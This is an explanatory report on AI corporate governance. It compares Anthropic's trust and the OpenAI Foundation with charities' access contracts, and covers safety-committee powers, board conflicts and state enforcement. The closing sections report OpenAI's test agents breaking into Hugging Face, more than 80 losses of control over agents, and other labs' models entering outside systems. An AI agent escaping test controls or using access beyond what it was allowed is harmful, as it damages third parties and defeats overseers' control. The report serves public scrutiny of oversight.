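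The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, so they must hear about some of those decisions. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model for several months. Anthropic had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Gadinis added that Anthropic felt it was ahead of its competitors at the time. His account is evidence that the trust has some influence, but not that it could have stopped a release the founders wanted.

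The directors the trust elects learn much more than the trustees do, but they owe their duties to the company and may not be free to tell the trustees everything. Unlike OpenAI's equivalent, the safety and risk committee belongs to the company's board. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Press accounts of the filing focus on votes and leave unclear whether the trustees have their own staff, budget or lawyers, or whether they may use Anthropic's models and unpublished research. Any such terms would probably be in the filing's chapters on governance and capital stock or in the trust agreement. Anthropic is not known to have publicly promised the trust anything comparable to the Foundation's free access.

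The trust also has a place to speak in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with about two pages of commentary from the trustees. Before that, the company assesses its own progress on five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits widely. The company chose the goals and the evidence. Legal experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an AP story, said that Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. The commentary is weak evidence of independent access, because the trustees could have written it using only the report. It would be better evidence if the trustees listed the records they had examined and any they had asked for and not received, as METR does in its reviews of Anthropic.

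### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has set aside no shares for the trust, but in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) it committed 5 percent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for the listing, those shares would be worth $75 billion. The Fund could make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

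The company's board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. Anthropic hadn't disclosed the baseline when it announced the Fund, and the wording allows two calculations. With a baseline of $1.5 trillion, for example, a rise to $6 trillion would be 300 percent, or six steps of 50 percent, which would bring the Fund to 17 percent. If each step is instead measured from the one before, only three fit below $6 trillion, and the Fund would reach 11 percent, a difference worth $360 billion. Either way, the Fund has no right to the additions, because the board decides whether to make them. The Foundation's warrant is firmer, because if the price rises far enough, OpenAI's board can't simply decide to withhold the shares.

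The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Because Anthropic owns the Fund, the shares haven't left the company's control. Shares held by a company's own subsidiary don't dilute the other shareholders until the subsidiary sells them or gives them away, and an attorney general ordinarily has no charitable assets to supervise until a charity receives something. The Fund's shares are also non-voting, according to thezvi, so they give neither the trust nor the company's managers extra votes.

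The trust influences the Fund mainly through the directors it elects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that Anthropic promised further details of the Fund's governance, so the trustees might still get a formal role. Anthropic says that roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to public purposes, counting the Fund, the founders' pledge to donate 80 percent of their wealth and a programme that matches employees' donations. About three-quarters of that depends on pledges by individuals, which the trust doesn't control either.

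### The trust beside the OpenAI Foundation

| | Anthropic's trust | The OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Elects and removes three of seven directors; nominates a fourth, subject to the nominating committee's consent | Appoints every director; can veto a sale or a change of mission |
| Power over a model's release | Only through the directors it elects | Its safety committee can halt a release |
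| Equity | None | About 22 percent by estimate, and a warrant |
| Access | Advance notice of some board actions under the 2023 terms; no publicly known right to models or research | Free technology, staff and other resources that it reasonably requires |
| Staff | No publicly known staff or budget | A small grant-making staff; no known staff for oversight |
| Supervision by an attorney general | No known agreement with one | California and Delaware |
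| How it could lose its power | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders dissolve it | Its own board gives up its special stock, after notice to California |

The trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a goal rather than to benefit named people. Under the 2023 terms, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. These investors could act if the trustees broke the rules, but they have little reason to act if the trustees are merely too passive. An attorney general who intervened would find almost no property to protect, because the trust's only known asset is a share with no economic value.

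### Whether a body without wealth judges better

There is a good case that owning nothing makes the trustees better judges. The Foundation's stake is worth roughly $275 billion, so a delay that cut OpenAI's share price by 5 percent would cost it nearly $14 billion that it could have spent on medical research. Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing from a similar delay. They also have no programmes that need free computing power or borrowed engineers, so the company can't reward them with either. Nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, whereas Anthropic's trustees are independent of its management.

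The argument against this arrangement is that a body with no money or projects of its own has few ways to learn about the company independently. A foundation that uses a company's models every day will notice when they behave oddly, and it can afford to hire people to find out why. Trustees with other careers see mostly what the company sends them, much like the charity in *Redlands*. People with nothing to gain or lose may also put less effort into finding out.

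A paper that Fortune (2026) reported on argues that the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 harmed investors and their own mission, since he returned and the directors who cared most about safety left. OpenAI's independent directors owned no shares in the company, so they were about as free from financial interest as Anthropic's trustees are now, but they still couldn't win over the staff. The trustees could face the same difficulty with employees who are much richer.

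But the Foundation's wealth hasn't visibly given it better information either. An overseer needs only a modest budget, which doesn't require owning shares. Anthropic could give the same access it gives METR to a few reviewers who answer to the trustees. If the company committed several years of funding in advance, its managers couldn't cut the budget after an unwelcome finding, and the trustees would still have no stake in the share price.

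## What terms have charities outside AI won from companies?

Charities that depend on companies for a technology negotiated over access long before AI, mostly in medicine. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that funds it, but the Gates Foundation and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation didn't control the companies they dealt with, so they required rights as a condition of funding.

### Mozilla's royalty

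The Mozilla Foundation, a charity, wholly owns Mozilla Corporation, which develops the Firefox web browser, so no outside investors share the profits. The Foundation also owns the trademarks, and the Corporation pays to use them. Mozilla (2025) says the Foundation's businesses generate funds that go back to it for its nonprofit purposes.

In 2023 the Mozilla Corporation paid the Mozilla Foundation $18 million for the trademark licence, according to The Libre News' *behind mozillas finances*. The Foundation also reported about $35 million of investment income, most of it dividends from the Corporation. Mozilla's total revenue that year was about $653 million, so the royalty was about 2.8 percent of it. The contract rate would be higher if it applies to only part of that revenue.

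The same article counts $10 million from Mozilla.ai, the group's AI company, as money the Foundation received. The Foundation more probably paid Mozilla.ai, because the company was new in 2023 and Mozilla had promised to put $30 million into it.

The Mozilla Corporation owes a royalty on sales even in a year when it makes a loss, whereas its directors can decide not to pay a dividend. The trademark also keeps its value as the technology changes. Mozilla has rewritten much of Firefox, but the Corporation still needs the name. By contrast, the research that OpenAI's nonprofit licensed to its partnership in 2019 was soon out of date.

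The exact rate matters little to the Mozilla Foundation, because any money the Corporation doesn't pay as a royalty stays in a company the Foundation owns. It would matter much more to the OpenAI Foundation, because OpenAI's other shareholders would bear most of the cost. On annual revenue of $50 billion, a 2.8 percent royalty would be $1.4 billion a year, which the Foundation could spend without selling any shares. Investors would resist, because, as far as anyone knows, the terms on which they bought their shares include no such royalty.

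Mozilla is a weaker model for independence. Mitchell Baker chaired the boards of both the Foundation and the Corporation for many years, and ran the Corporation for part of that time. The boards got separate chairs only after she left in 2025. The Foundation's income also depends heavily on Google, which provides about three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue by paying to be Firefox's default search engine.

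### The Gates Foundation's price ceiling and licence

The Gates Foundation pays drug and vaccine companies to work on diseases that mainly affect poor countries, on conditions it calls Global Access. Under its contract with Vir Biotechnology (2022), a California company, these conditions require Vir to promptly share the knowledge it gains and to make the resulting products available at an affordable price to the people in developing countries who need them most.

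Vir first accepted these terms in December 2016, when the foundation bought $20 million of its shares. At least half the money had to go to vaccines against HIV and tuberculosis, and the rest could support the technology behind them, which uses a weakened virus to carry the vaccine. In January 2022 the foundation agreed to buy about $40 million more, to pay for antibodies against HIV and malaria.

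The contract limits what Vir can charge in developing countries to the cost of making the product plus a margin, whatever it charges in rich countries. Vir blacked out the margin and the definition of cost in the public copy. The foundation can inspect Vir's records to check that it complies.

The foundation also needs a way to get the products if Vir stops making them. Its standard grant terms include a humanitarian licence, which lets the foundation, or a company it chooses, make and sell the funded products for people in developing countries without paying royalties. Under those terms the licence exists from the start of the grant. Vir's version is also in the signed contract, but the foundation can use it only while one of these triggers applies:

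- Vir has seriously broken its access duties or the rules on spending the foundation's money.
- Vir says in writing that it can't or won't continue an agreed project, or fails to continue within a set time after the foundation gives notice.
- Vir enters bankruptcy or a similar proceeding.

The licence covers Vir's underlying technology as well as the products, because another manufacturer would probably need both. Vir must make reasonable efforts to help whoever takes over, though the foundation pays the outside costs. If Vir denies that a trigger has occurred, the two sides negotiate for a fixed period. After that, the foundation can start using the licence even if the dispute continues, subject to conditions omitted from the public copy.

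The foundation can also get its money out if Vir breaks its duties and doesn't put things right in time. Vir must then buy back the foundation's shares or find someone who will, for either the amount the foundation paid or the market value averaged over thirty trading days, whichever is higher. For example, if the foundation had paid $40 million for shares now worth $25 million, it could sell them on the stock exchange and Vir would owe it the other $15 million. If someone bought the whole company at a higher price within a year, the foundation could also claim the difference. Vir's access duties would continue after the foundation had sold its shares.

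A company running out of money may be unable to pay for a buyback, which the contract requires only as far as the law allows. The licence therefore protects better against bankruptcy, while the buyback works best when a financially healthy company has lost interest in poor countries.

Anyone who buys Vir or the relevant technology must accept the access duties in writing, but the duties don't cover technology that the buyer already owned or later develops without using the funded work.

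The foundation has made similar agreements with other vaccine companies. Novavax's *Global Access Commitments Agreement* (2022) accompanies a grant of up to $89.1 million, and Icosavax's *Global Access and Price Commitment Agreement* (2022) forms part of a grant from 2020.

ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail their COVID-19* pointed out that Bill Gates and others had used such voluntary agreements to argue against waiving patents on vaccines, and questioned whether the foundation's investments in companies had served the charitable purpose that tax law requires. In 2019 the foundation invested $55 million in BioNTech, which later developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer. Rich countries got most of the early doses. This doesn't prove that BioNTech broke its promises, because the investment was for work on HIV and tuberculosis, but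 it shows that rights over named diseases may not cover a company's most important product. Vir's contract partly deals with this by letting the foundation propose new diseases, which Vir can't unreasonably refuse.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's bet on Vertex

Cystic fibrosis, a genetic disease that fills the lungs with thick mucus, affects about 30,000 people in the United States. That is a small market for a drug company, so the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation began paying companies to look for treatments. In 1998 it made an award through an affiliate to Aurora Biosciences, which Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought in 2001. Vertex's *Form 8-K* (2004) includes a contract under which the charity would pay about $21 million over two years. BioWorld later reported another $22 million to support research through 2008.

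The research could pursue two kinds of drug, potentiators and correctors. Vertex had the final vote on most research decisions, but a panel of outside experts would settle disagreements about whether a compound was good enough to develop. If Vertex concentrated on the kind of drug that the charity thought less promising, the charity could end the contract and pay Vertex for an exclusive licence to the other.

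Vertex also had to show the chemical structures of its compounds to the charity's chemistry advisers, but not to the rest of the charity. The advisers promised to keep the structures confidential. The charity could have an outside laboratory test Vertex's leading compounds, and if ordinary tests didn't work, the laboratory could borrow Vertex's own test methods.

In 2005 Vertex chose potentiators, with the charity's agreement, and selected the compound VX-770, according to a later contract between the charity and Vertex. US regulators approved VX-770 in 2012 under the name Kalydeco.

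The charity was entitled to royalties on sales, but its 2004 contract required it to give Vertex 60 days to negotiate before selling the royalty rights to anyone else. In 2014 it sold most of these rights to Royalty Pharma, an investment company, for $3.3 billion, roughly 22 times the $150 million or so it had put into the research. The sale let the charity spend the money at once and removed the risk that those royalties would fall if a competitor's drug replaced Vertex's. But by 2023 Royalty Pharma was collecting more than $800 million a year from the rights, so the charity might have done better by keeping them.

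Kalydeco went on sale at about $300,000 a year per patient. The 2004 contract's sales terms covered marketing rights, effort and royalties but did not limit the drug's price. A charity that receives a share of sales gains from high prices, which can conflict with its duty to patients. The Gates Foundation's price ceiling avoids this problem, though a company can accept a ceiling more easily in poor countries because it can still profit in rich ones.

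### Carrying on when a company stops

A charity can pay for years of research and then see the company abandon it for something more profitable. The 2004 contract dealt with this through an interruption licence, which worked as follows:

1. The funded research period ends, but no drug has reached the market. Vertex then stops making reasonable efforts on one of the two approaches for more than 180 days in a row.
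2. The charity sends a written notice.
3. Vertex can avoid losing the compounds it was developing by starting on another from the same programme within 30 days. It must then continue for at least 360 days.
4. Otherwise, the charity gets an exclusive, irrevocable, worldwide licence to develop that group of compounds for lung diseases, and pays Vertex an agreed sum.
5. Vertex hands over its test results, the chemical structures, laboratory procedures, any remaining stocks and information on how to make more.

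Read literally, the contract gives the charity its licence only if the rescue in step 3 happens, rather than letting Vertex use the rescue to avoid the licence. This is surely a drafting mistake, but the charity could have spent months in court over it.

A simpler version appears in Schaner and Lubitz's *Foundation Agreement with Biotechnology/Pharmaceutical Company* (2020), a law firm's model contract for awards of up to about $5 million. After receiving notice, the company has 30 days to show that it is still working or promise to resume within 90 days. Otherwise, the licence takes effect. The charity can instead choose to receive the larger of an agreed multiple of its award and the award plus interest.

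If the charity disputes the company's answer, an arbitrator must choose one side's proposal without changing it, which gives both sides a reason to make moderate proposals. Once the licence takes effect, even the company can't use the technology for that product, and it has 90 days to hand over the data. The model contract also invokes a section of US bankruptcy law that lets a licensee keep using intellectual property when a bankrupt owner abandons the contract.

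The charity has had to continue a company's work in practice. In early 2009 Altus Pharmaceuticals stopped developing Trizytek, an enzyme treatment for people with cystic fibrosis that the charity had helped to fund. Altus Pharmaceuticals' *License Agreement* (2009) with the charity's affiliate is dated 20 February that year. Another company, Alnara, then took over the drug and submitted it to US regulators, who declined to approve it in 2011. The licence allowed the project to continue, but the charity still needed a company with the staff and money to finish the work.

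### What would work for AI

An interruption licence that depended on the company stopping work would suit AI poorly. The charity could send Vertex a notice only after 180 days of inactivity, and an AI developer might replace its best model in that time. If the company paused work on a dangerous model, a licence like the charity's would also let someone else continue, even though a safety-minded nonprofit would want the work to stay paused.

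The Foundation's fallback rights should therefore begin when the company fails to provide access. The two could agree, for example, that the company has ten days to supply a model after a safety request and thirty days after a request for a grant programme. The rights could also begin if the company goes bankrupt, is sold, or withdraws a model that a hospital or a farming service still relies on.

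A licence that exists before any dispute would be a clear improvement on OpenAI's access clause, which, as far as is publicly known, obliges the company to provide things but doesn't itself grant a licence. If the company refuses, the Foundation may need a court order before it gets anything. A licence would already give the Foundation permission to use the technology, so the company would have to go to court to stop it. A right to use the model during a dispute, like the one in Vir's contract, would be especially valuable when a release is weeks away.

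But permission to run a model is useless without the weights or a way to reach them. Business customers have long used software escrow for a similar problem. An independent firm holds a copy of the program's source code and releases it if the supplier fails. The company could deposit the weights of each new model, along with the code and instructions for running it, but this would give thieves another place to steal the weights from. For the most capable models, it would be safer to use a secure workspace on a cloud provider's computers that the Foundation had paid for in advance and the company could not close.

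The Foundation could afford the computing power for testing and small programmes. One copy of even a very large model can run on one or a few servers. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, an eight-chip server would cost about $210,000 a year. A service for millions of people would need far more servers. The Foundation would also need engineers who could keep the model running without the company's help, much as the cystic fibrosis charity needed Alnara.

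A model also loses its value faster than a drug. Kalydeco is the same molecule that regulators approved in 2012, and it still works. A two-year-old model may be good enough to advise farmers on crop diseases, and a hospital may prefer a version that never changes. But an old model is of little use for overseeing the company, because reviewers need to know what the next one can do.

The OpenAI Foundation's licence would therefore have to cover each new model automatically. The Gates Foundation's contract with Vir similarly covers later improvements to Vir's technology, but it excludes a buyer's own technology. That exception would be much more damaging in AI, because a buyer could move all the company's customers to its own models and leave the charity with rights to a model that nobody was improving. The OpenAI Foundation can veto a sale while it holds its Class N stock, so it could demand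 that any buyer extend the access rights to the buyer's own models.

The price ceiling could help organisations that the Foundation funds, since the company has promised free services only to the Foundation itself. Suppose a model costs the company $2 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and the list price is $10. A network of clinics that used 50 billion tokens a year would pay $500,000 at the list price. With a ceiling of cost plus 10 percent, it would pay $110,000, and the price would fall automatically as the model became cheaper to run. The contract would have to exclude the cost of training the model, or the company could add billions of dollars to the "cost" and make the ceiling useless. Vir's definition of cost also excludes a list of items, although the list is hidden in the public copy.

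The right to make a company buy back a charity's shares would work less well with AI developers. Vir could plausibly find $60 million, but OpenAI's company couldn't buy back a stake worth roughly $275 billion. A fixed payment for each refused request would be more practical, though money is a poor substitute for access to an unreleased model.

These terms also depend on someone being willing to use them. The Gates Foundation's staff, who don't work for Vir, can decide that Vir has broken its promises. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also direct the company that would receive the notice. The contract could let Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, send the notice and start using the licence on their own authority.

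## Has the OpenAI Foundation used its rights, and who can enforce them?

The Foundation is publicly known to have used its rights in two ways. It has appointed new directors to the company's board, and its Safety and Security Committee has delayed models. There is no public record of the Foundation making a request under the Support and Services Agreement, using a veto, or removing a director.

### The safety committee's powers

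The committee belongs to the Foundation but oversees work inside the company. Under the Foundation's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee keeps the authority that the nonprofit's board gave it in a written resolution of 15 September 2024. That authority includes reviewing safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment", so the committee can examine how the company trains and tests a model as well as the decision whether to release it.

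Paragraph 9 of the agreement requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. Under paragraph 11, the committee can demand extra precautions or stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. For example, the company might allow the release of models that score below a certain level on a test of hacking skill. If the committee doubts the test, it can still hold back a model that scored below that level.

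The contract and the 2024 resolution are unpublished, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly what counts as a safety or security matter. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The company could argue that a military contract is ordinary business, because it changes who uses a model and not how the company tests it. The committee could reply that a model's safety depends on what people use it for. If the company's view prevailed, its directors could weigh revenue from the contract against the mission.

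The rules the committee uses to judge releases are also out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and doesn't reflect the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for models with "critical" abilities before it built one. By early September 2026 it had put its Astra model in that category for hacking without updating the framework, according to Not For Private Gain. Any committee member who reviewed Astra therefore had no agreed standard for judging the company's precautions. OpenAI had promised an update in August, after the breach at Hugging Face.

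### Two formal delays

Most of what outsiders know about the committee's record comes from the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Other releases were delayed because the committee asked for more data before its final review. He added that nobody had resisted.

Kolter testified under oath, and his account is specific enough to show that the committee has done more than receive reports. Not For Private Gain, which quoted the trial transcript, called the testimony encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The committee had this authority for more than a year before the recapitalization, so both formal delays may have happened under the old structure.

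The company also agreed to both delays when the committee requested them. As far as is publicly known, the committee has never had to overrule managers who wanted to go ahead. It may have real authority, or it may have asked only for delays that managers could easily accept. Kolter's testimony is consistent with either explanation. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain worried that the Foundation's warrant, which pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold, could bias the committee towards speed. Both delays may have happened before the Foundation received the warrant, so they don't show whether it has that effect.

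Delays caused by data requests matter most for access, because the committee can get information about a model awaiting approval by refusing to finish its review. Managers who want to launch the model then have a strong reason to answer quickly. This works without the access clause, but only for models close to release.

### Before and after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's own agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI realised this only about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

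Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the committee took part in the decisions that led to the breach, or whether anyone had told it about earlier failures of OpenAI's test environments. The California agreement wouldn't have guaranteed that the committee knew about those failures. Kolter receives the same information as the company's directors, so a problem that employees don't report to the company's board, or don't recognise as serious, may never reach him. The committee also couldn't use a pending release as leverage, because the company was still testing the models.

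The committee had authority over testing practices. It could have asked months earlier how the company monitored its tests, and required better monitoring if the answer was poor. Whether it did either is not public. This is the main gap in the committee's record, because the breach concerned the kind of decision the Foundation kept control over in 2025.

OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain thought this appropriate but doubted that a few part-time directors with no known staff could do it properly. It wants OpenAI to disclose when it told the committee about each incident and how the committee responded.

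OpenAI's account mostly describes the company's own steps. The company published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and slowed some training, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. If the committee approved the restart or set conditions for it, publishing that decision would be good evidence of active oversight. Not For Private Gain's September report describes the restart but doesn't mention any role for the committee.

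The same report assesses all twenty commitments that OpenAI made to the two attorneys general. It rates five as compliant, including the committee's power to require precautions, because of Kolter's testimony. It presumes compliance with another eight for lack of evidence either way. It rates three as "potentially noncompliant": the commitments to put the mission first on safety, give the Foundation free staff and resources, and keep the company's directors independent. It rates the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. These are critics' ratings, but the eight presumed ones support their complaint that outsiders can't check most of what OpenAI promised.

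### Nine directors on both boards

In July 2026 the Foundation used its appointment power to add two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the company's board. Both also joined the Foundation's board. According to Not For Private Gain, each runs a business that is a large enough customer to be profiled on OpenAI's website. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including these two, also sit on the company's board.

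Some of the nine have other ties to the company's business. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists several that emerged from documents in the Musk trial:

- Sam Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner.
- Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California agreement.

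Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in October 2025, KPBS (2025) reported. D'Angelo's shares matter particularly for safety because he was one of the safety committee's four members when the board made it an independent body in September 2024. The others were Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. A shareholder in a chip supplier benefits if OpenAI keeps training large models.

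The California agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the others can all pass a narrow test of independence. The agreement also requires yearly training on the different duties directors owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer gives that training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors when to put the Foundation's interests ahead of the company's.

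The overlap between the two boards makes a contract between the Foundation and the company hard to enforce. Suppose the company is two months late with incident reports the Foundation requested. The Foundation's remedy would be to sue, or at least threaten to. If all eleven directors vote, that takes six votes, so Kolter and Paul Christiano would need four of the nine who also direct the company. Those four would be accusing their own company of breaking a contract, perhaps because of a decision they had made themselves.

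Under Delaware law, a shareholder in an ordinary company can bring a claim on the company's behalf if most directors can't judge it impartially. A charity has no shareholders, so the claim may never be brought.

The overlap can also help the Foundation, because directors who want it to have access can tell the company's managers to provide it, with no need for a lawsuit. This works as long as the nine directors want the Foundation to look closely at their company.

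### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline to appoint a second director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* called this "the bare minimum" and suggested it was a public relations move, since it followed the Hugging Face breach. The timing is consistent with that, but also with a board that had an October deadline and wanted a safety expert after a serious failure.

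Paragraph 14 requires that "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Even the critics treat this condition as met, although "current" could mean a director who was already there in October 2025, in which case someone should have left the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its version as requiring two directors outside the company's board, which Christiano clearly satisfies.

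Christiano's arrival raised the number of directors who sit only on the Foundation's board from one to two. The Foundation can now form the two-person committee specified in Delaware's statute for cases where most of a board has a conflict, without using anyone who sits on both boards. If the full board gave them the authority, Kolter and Christiano could review a change to the access contract. If the other members of the safety committee from September 2024 are still there, two of its five members now sit only on the Foundation's board.

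Either man might also be able to sue. In 1964 California's Supreme Court let a minority of a medical college's trustees sue the majority over a plan that the minority said betrayed the college's charitable purpose. The court reasoned that an attorney general can't watch every charity and that trustees know what is going on inside. Both men can already see the Foundation's records. But suing fellow directors is a drastic step, and a court might not follow the California case because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation.

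### What the attorneys general can do

California's attorney general is the outsider with the most ways to check on the Foundation. The table sets out those in the California agreement.

| Tool | What California gets | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings (paragraph 18) | Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year; senior company staff every quarter, or more often if needed | No mention of the Safety and Security Committee |
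| Annual report (17) | A public account of progress towards the mission | The company writes it, with no required contents |
| Safety committee's contract (9) | A prompt copy of the contract and of material amendments | A copy may arrive after the change |
| Safety committee's authority (11) | Advance notice of material changes | No minimum period |
| Major transactions (19) | 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California | No veto |
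| Outside experts (20) | Specialists at the Foundation's expense | Only for reviewing the 21-day notices |
| Court (24) | Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco | The company isn't a party |

The Foundation's notice must include all the material facts. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so the 21 days don't start until the notice is complete. The state could use that time to hire valuers and, if it disliked what they found, ask a judge to stop the deal.

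The attorneys general also have general powers over charities, which reach further than the agreement. In its November 2025 analysis, Not For Private Gain argued that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors kept company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. That is probably right in principle, but a state would have to prove the committee's motive, and judges are reluctant to second-guess directors who read the evidence and reached a defensible conclusion. A committee that never asked for the evidence would be easier to challenge.

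California can also penalise OpenAI under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, if the company breaks its own published safety rules. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain considers weaker than the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework largely covers models that OpenAI releases, and much less of what happens to a model inside the company. The Foundation's committee is not limited in this way, so its powers over a model still in testing may be broader than the state's under SB 53.

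### The first annual report

The annual report is the easiest of these promises to check, because anyone can see whether it has been published. The first was due by 28 October 2026, counting from the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain had found none by early September, and it is unconfirmed whether the company has published one since.

The company could meet the deadline with a report that contains very little. It has to "demonstrate" progress towards the mission, and a list of useful products and grants could be enough. Not For Private Gain called for the report to cover eight topics, including how often the safety committee had used its powers, how directors handle their two roles, and how much staff, money and technology the committee receives. It also called for figures on that support so that readers can compare one year with the next. For example, if a report said the committee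 had two full-time analysts and 10,000 chip-hours, readers could spot a cut the following year, which they couldn't do if it said only "extensive resources".

### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Donors and competitors have a weaker position than attorneys general. Someone who gives money to a charity usually can't sue later over how it uses the money, unless the gift came with enforceable conditions. Elon Musk argued that his gifts to OpenAI did. He sued in February 2024, then withdrew that case and filed another in federal court in August. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by adopting a structure with a for-profit arm, and that Microsoft had helped them.

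Musk asked the court to order the return of more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and unwind the recapitalization, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). OpenAI argued that his donations came with no promise that it would stay a nonprofit, and that he had himself wanted a for-profit arm under his control.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took about 90 minutes to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have departed from it, but she adopted it at once and said substantial evidence supported it. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The charitable trust claim therefore failed if Musk had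 known about the alleged harm before August 2021, and the jury found that he had.

No court decided whether OpenAI's founders had broken a charitable trust, or whether the nonprofit got enough for what it licensed away in 2019. The verdict doesn't bind the attorneys general. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable property, so a claim about the 2019 licence could be in time until about 2029. In the California agreement, Bonta promised not to object to the recapitalization, but both sides kept their rights over other transactions.

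Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported in July that an appeal had reached that court, but it came from his company xAI in a separate trade secrets case. An appeal by Musk in the charity case is unconfirmed.

The trial informed the public more than it helped the charity. Kolter's account of the delays, Taylor's description of the Foundation as a grant-maker and the documents about directors' investments all came out because Musk sued. But Musk was also a competitor with an interest in damaging OpenAI, as its lawyers repeatedly pointed out, and a rival's lawsuit is an unreliable way to supervise a charity. OpenAI won partly by proving that he sued too late, but it also stressed in its defence that a nonprofit board still runs the business. That argument will be weaker in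 a future lawsuit if the Foundation doesn't use its control.

Advocacy groups can only ask officials to act. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked California Attorney General Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract. Bonta doesn't have to tell the coalition what he does with the request.

### California's lawsuit

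California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026. In October he subpoenaed OpenAI for information about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court, and the state may name up to 100 more defendants later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

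The state's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a large number of people. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during tests, a number taken from OpenAI's own reports to the state. IBTimes UK cautions that these weren't 80 separate cyberattacks.

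Bonta called the breach predictable. He also said OpenAI had itself warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained unfairly, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for either. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person who received a misleading statement. If a million Californians received one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

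OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He has a point about the other labs, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, but that doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI itself made misleading statements. No court had ruled on any of the suit's claims by mid-November.

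According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state's lawsuit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. The Foundation's safety committee could have required both without going to court. The committee may have done so since July, but the state evidently doesn't think the existing arrangements are enough.

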